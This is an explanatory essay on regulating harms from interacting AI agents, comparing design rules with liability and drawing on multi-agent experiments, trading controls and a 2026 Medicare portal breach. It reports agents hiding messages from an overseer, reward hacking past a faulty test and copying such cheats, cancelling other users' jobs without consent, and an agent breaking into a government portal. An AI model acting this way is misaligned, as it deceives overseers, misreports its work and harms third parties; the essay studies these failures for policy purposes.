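Overcharges are relatively easy to regulate because economists can estimate them in money, sales records show which sellers charged them, and courts can order repayment. Other harms from interacting agents often lack at least one of these features, which changes how design rules compare with outcome rules.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as keeping prices high.

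| Failure | Example | Can anyone measure the harm? | Can they trace it to one party? | Can they repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two self-driving cars block an ambulance | Yes, as a delay or an injury | Rarely, if each car followed a valid convention | Not if the patient dies |
| Conflict | Fishing agents empty a shared lake | Yes, by counting fish | In part, from each agent's catch | Slowly, if at all |
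| Collusion between sellers | Both sellers keep charging 10 | Only with a benchmark | In part, since it takes at least two sellers | Yes, with money |
| Collusion against an overseer | Two agents exchange hidden messages | Only if somebody notices | Only if somebody kept the messages and can decode them | That depends on what the agents did next |

Hammond and colleagues produced the first of these failures in an experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, but the two specialised models failed in 31 of 40. Neither developer would have found a fault by testing its own model alone, and a court would have no good reason to blame one more than the other. A design rule solves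 the problem easily, because the government only has to choose which side vehicles should pull over to.

An outcome rule is better suited to conflict over a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. A regulator could set a quota for each agent's catch without knowing anything about its software. The regulator would need to estimate how much fishing the lake can sustain, but wouldn't have to work out which agent had provoked the others.

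Hidden communication is the hardest case for an outcome rule, because a regulator that waits for visible harm may never learn that two agents were coordinating. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

Even when the harm is obvious, the law may not hold anyone responsible for it. Hammond and colleagues point out that liability often requires that someone failed to take reasonable care, and that courts have rarely had to decide what developers and users should expect of an agent. If several parties are at fault, a court must also divide the damages among them. Joint and several liability could help, since it lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of them, who can then seek contributions from the rest.

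### Four conditions for acting in advance

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists the four considerations that law and economics normally uses to choose between regulation before harm and liability after it: whether the regulator or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay for all the harm they cause, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. This choice is close to the one between design rules and outcome rules, because most design rules apply in advance and most penalties for bad outcomes come later. The two choices differ in that a regulator can also test an agent's behaviour before release.

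Suppose a firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $400,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so the precaution is worth buying. But if the firm has only $20 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is $200,000. If victims also identify the firm only half of the time, the expected payment falls to $100,000. The firm saves money by leaving the risk in place, no matter how accurate the courts are.

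Liability, however, often costs less to administer than inspection. Inspecting 10,000 agents at $5,000 each would cost $50 million. If 20 of them caused harm and each lawsuit cost $500,000, liability would cost $10 million. This difference favours liability where harm is rare, modest and easy to trace.

Of the four conditions, knowledge is the hardest to apply to interacting agents. A firm usually knows its own agent better than any regulator does, which is a reason to leave the precautions to the firm. But the firm may know nothing about the other agents its agent will encounter, as in the driving experiment. A platform or regulator that can observe all the agents may understand their interaction better, even if it knows less about each one.

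*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and firms can escape liability if nobody sues or if they can't pay. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) adds that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable and discourage firms from useful activity. It argues that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from liability altogether and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Full protection would be risky for interacting agents if the standard covered each agent on its own, since two compliant agents can still cause harm together.

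### Cheating that spreads between agents

Four sets of experiments from late 2026 suggest which design rules might work for such interactions. All four used language models with fixed weights as agents, so any change in the agents' behaviour came from their instructions, their information or the other agents around them.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so a correct solution failed. The agent could be honest and either submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

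Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which showed the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the tests had accepted it. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was often enough:

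| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting figure for GPT-5.6 Luna came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents after Vaid removed it from their instructions. Like the pricing prompts, the sentence had a large effect even though it mentioned no wrongdoing.

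Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not justify a list of approved models, because how models rank may depend on the task as well as the version. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although the record nearly always labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, so an outcome rule that penalises each cheat after the fact would leave the example in place for the next agent.

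This suggests limiting what agents can observe by having the system delete rejected work before other agents can read it. The rule is easy to write, and an inspector could check it by comparing the rejected submissions with the shared record. Vaid did not test it, though the 4% cheating rate among agents that saw only honest work is encouraging. The rule would probably not eliminate cheating, because 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

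A limit on memory has more direct support. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. A rule could require a new conversation for each task, and a regulator could check compliance in the firm's logs. The firm would lose any useful context from the old conversation.

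Warnings also reduced cheating. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. After three further rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings about the faulty test. No submission in these networks was labelled "accepted". In teams where the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, so a duty to warn is a weak substitute for correcting the record.

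### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Agents can also do worse in a team without copying any bad behaviour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine at building a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In this task, patients die if the program misses their sepsis. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. All the agents in a run used the same Anthropic model, and the researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times.

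The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those patients and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs, and the researchers compared the decisions of teams with those of single agents:

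| Model | Change in the share of sepsis cases caught, team against single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The most capable model had the largest gap. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, it had the smallest, losing 3 points while the others lost 12 to 17. A regulator could not have predicted how safe a model would be in a team on one task by testing it alone, or in a team on the other task.

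Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else in the group. A second model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Adjusting statistically for these behaviours reduced the estimated gap across all the models from 24 percentage points to 4. This explanation held up less well for the news recommender.

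Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single-agent level across the models. On the recommender task, it closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

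A regulator could turn this into a design rule for any team of agents that does safety-critical work. The rule would require a firm to make one agent responsible for the complete system, let that agent change every part, and give all the agents a written safety specification. An inspector could check this in the configuration files. However, the evidence comes from one company's models, and a firm could comply with a specification too vague to have any effect.

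An outcome rule also suits the sepsis program better than it suits most interactions. One firm deploys the whole team, so it is clear whom to hold responsible. A regulator could test the finished program on patient records and refuse to approve it if it missed too many cases, without asking how many agents had written it. Such a performance test before release is preferable to damages here because damages cannot revive a patient.

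### One agent for each user

Responsibility is harder to assign when each agent works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared something that could not satisfy all of them, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study covered 77 scenarios, most of which the researchers ran 20 times for each arrangement. These are results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send each other messages:

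| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

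The reasons differed between settings. In the computing budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

A rule that lets each agent change only its own user's jobs would stop agents from interfering with other users' jobs, and the software that manages the jobs could enforce it. But runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so a regulator would have to choose between protecting individual users and maximising the group's result. Even a rule about outcomes would involve this choice, because it has to define what counts as harm.

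The clearest candidate for a design rule is to block an agent from checking out until it has read all its messages. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in a setting where personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip. One user had made a particular request, and in nearly every run somebody sent it to the agent that placed the order. But new messages reached that agent with a delay, so it had received the request before ordering in only 47–67% of runs. When failed runs were repeated with the block, 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when they were repeated without any change. Letting only one lead agent check out worked no better than repeating the run unchanged.

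The rule "no order while messages are unread" applies to the ordering platform, so it works with any agent, and the platform can enforce it automatically. In the clinic, by contrast, the remedy was a set of detailed instructions, such as not offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit. These raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the 84% that a single agent achieved for all patients. A regulator could write those instructions down too, but they would be useful only in clinics.

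A team lead told to rank jobs by value also improved the use of the computing budget, and in teams of four or eight it did better than one agent serving everyone. In a market, though, such a lead could harm buyers, because an agent that set prices for all the sellers in a town could charge the monopoly price. Rules should therefore encourage a common coordinator only where cooperation among its users doesn't harm outsiders.

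A much smaller setting can help as well. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents shared a resource and could complete up to eight jobs. One set of groups received no number in their prompts, another received the same number for all nine agents, and a third received a different number for each agent:

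| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The different numbers helped the agents avoid all making the same choice. They had no effect on a third model, Haiku, which made the same choice in every condition. The rule would cost almost nothing, and an inspector could read the numbers in the prompts, but the rule would have to name the models it works for.

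### Limits and kill switches in automated trading

Financial regulators have the longest experience with interacting software. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The losses were easy to measure but hard to trace to one party. The exchanges reversed some of the losses by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those just before the crash.

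The rules that followed mostly don't restrict trading strategies. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. European rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to set similar limits, test their algorithms before using them, and keep a kill switch that can cancel all outstanding orders at once. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

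A pre-trade limit is a design rule, but it applies to the channel between the agent and the market. A firm that may not send orders above $10 million can check each order against that limit, whether the order comes from a person, a table of estimates or a neural network. A circuit breaker halts trading in response to an observed outcome, so no one has to determine first who started a crash, which would take investigators months.

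Another American agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, tried to go further. In 2015, it proposed that automated traders keep their source code in a repository that officials could inspect without a subpoena. Traders objected that this would put valuable secrets at risk. Under a 2016 revision, officials would have needed a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners to see the code. The agency withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.

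Two accidents show how much the limits' effectiveness depends on their settings. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Market Access Rule already applied, but Knight lacked adequate controls, and it later paid a $12 million penalty. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

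These cases don't establish how well the rules work overall, because nobody outside a firm sees the mistaken orders that its limits stop, and markets changed in many other ways after 2010. The Citigroup case does show that a crude limit can prevent an enormous loss without anyone having to understand the algorithm that sends the orders. Such a limit would do much less against collusion, because an agent that holds a price at 10 never sends an unusual order.

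Hammond and colleagues suggest extending this approach to other important systems of agents. A regulator might make agents pause when their behaviour crosses a threshold, return them to an earlier strategy, limit the size and frequency of their learning updates, or cap the number that interact. The first two are similar to existing trading controls. A limit on learning updates would face the same difficulties as a limit on learning rates in pricing, including that each market would need a different limit.

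### A breach that the government learned of months later

Stock prices are public, so anyone could see the flash crash as it happened. For many harms from agents, however, only the firm that runs the agents has records. The 2026 breach of an Australian government website involved a single agent rather than an interaction between agents, but it shows that an outcome rule is hard to enforce when only the firm responsible knows what happened.

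Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
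| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports that it retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

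The direct harm was small, but for 83 days the victim could not have sued, demanded a repair or even fixed the vulnerability, because it did not know about the breach. This is an example of Shavell's third condition. A higher penalty for such breaches would not have solved the problem and might have made it worse, since a firm that expects a large fine has more reason to stay silent. An outcome rule for this kind of harm needs a separate duty to report incidents by a deadline, with a penalty for not reporting that exceeds the benefit of staying silent.

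A reporting duty also works only if the firm notices the incident. Information Age reports that OpenAI found this one in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. The law could require firms to keep logs and review them regularly, which Coglianese and Lazer would call a management-based rule. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that the government would also need a way to find out about firms that report nothing.

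The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation that the Australian government plans to introduce in 2027. A design rule might have prevented the breach, for instance by barring agents without safeguards from outside websites during testing. Such a rule is simple, but it would hinder legitimate tasks that require looking things up, such as researching medical spending.

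### Proposals from regulators and researchers

Britain is starting from the laws it already has. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announces a joint statement of 30 October by its four members, the country's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. In the statement, the regulators explain how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and describe how they will work together as use grows. This cooperation makes sense because an agent that shops, pays and shares its user's data can fall under several of these regulators in a single transaction.

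France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. It also noted that agents already recommended products in France but could not yet complete purchases there.

The concentration affects interactions between agents as well as competition. If those market shares reflect the number of agents in use, and the three suppliers have equal shares of 28%, two agents picked at random will come from the same one of these suppliers 23.5% of the time. Unequal shares would raise that figure. Agents from one supplier may make the same mistake at the same moment, which Hammond and colleagues call correlated failure. No individual user can prevent this by choosing carefully, and a court that examined only one agent's behaviour would miss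 it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, proposes action in five areas. Several of them would remove obstacles to liability that Shavell identified:

| Proposal | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|
| Standard identifiers for agents and registries of models | Victims can't tell whose agent harmed them |
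| Tests of how agents behave with other agents | A firm knows little about the agents its own will meet |
| Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Harm can spread before anyone assigns blame |
| Ways to identify and report incidents | Nobody sues over harm that stays secret |
| Liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards | A firm may be unable to pay, or may have too little reason to take care |

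Most of these proposals would leave the agent's memory, information and strategy to the firm. An identifier would have helped little in the Medicare case unless somebody had also noticed the intrusion, so the first and fourth proposals depend on each other. The second would catch failures like the one in the driving experiment if the test included agents from other developers. Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy could stop firms from arranging such tests among themselves, and suggest that governments help coordinate the tests.
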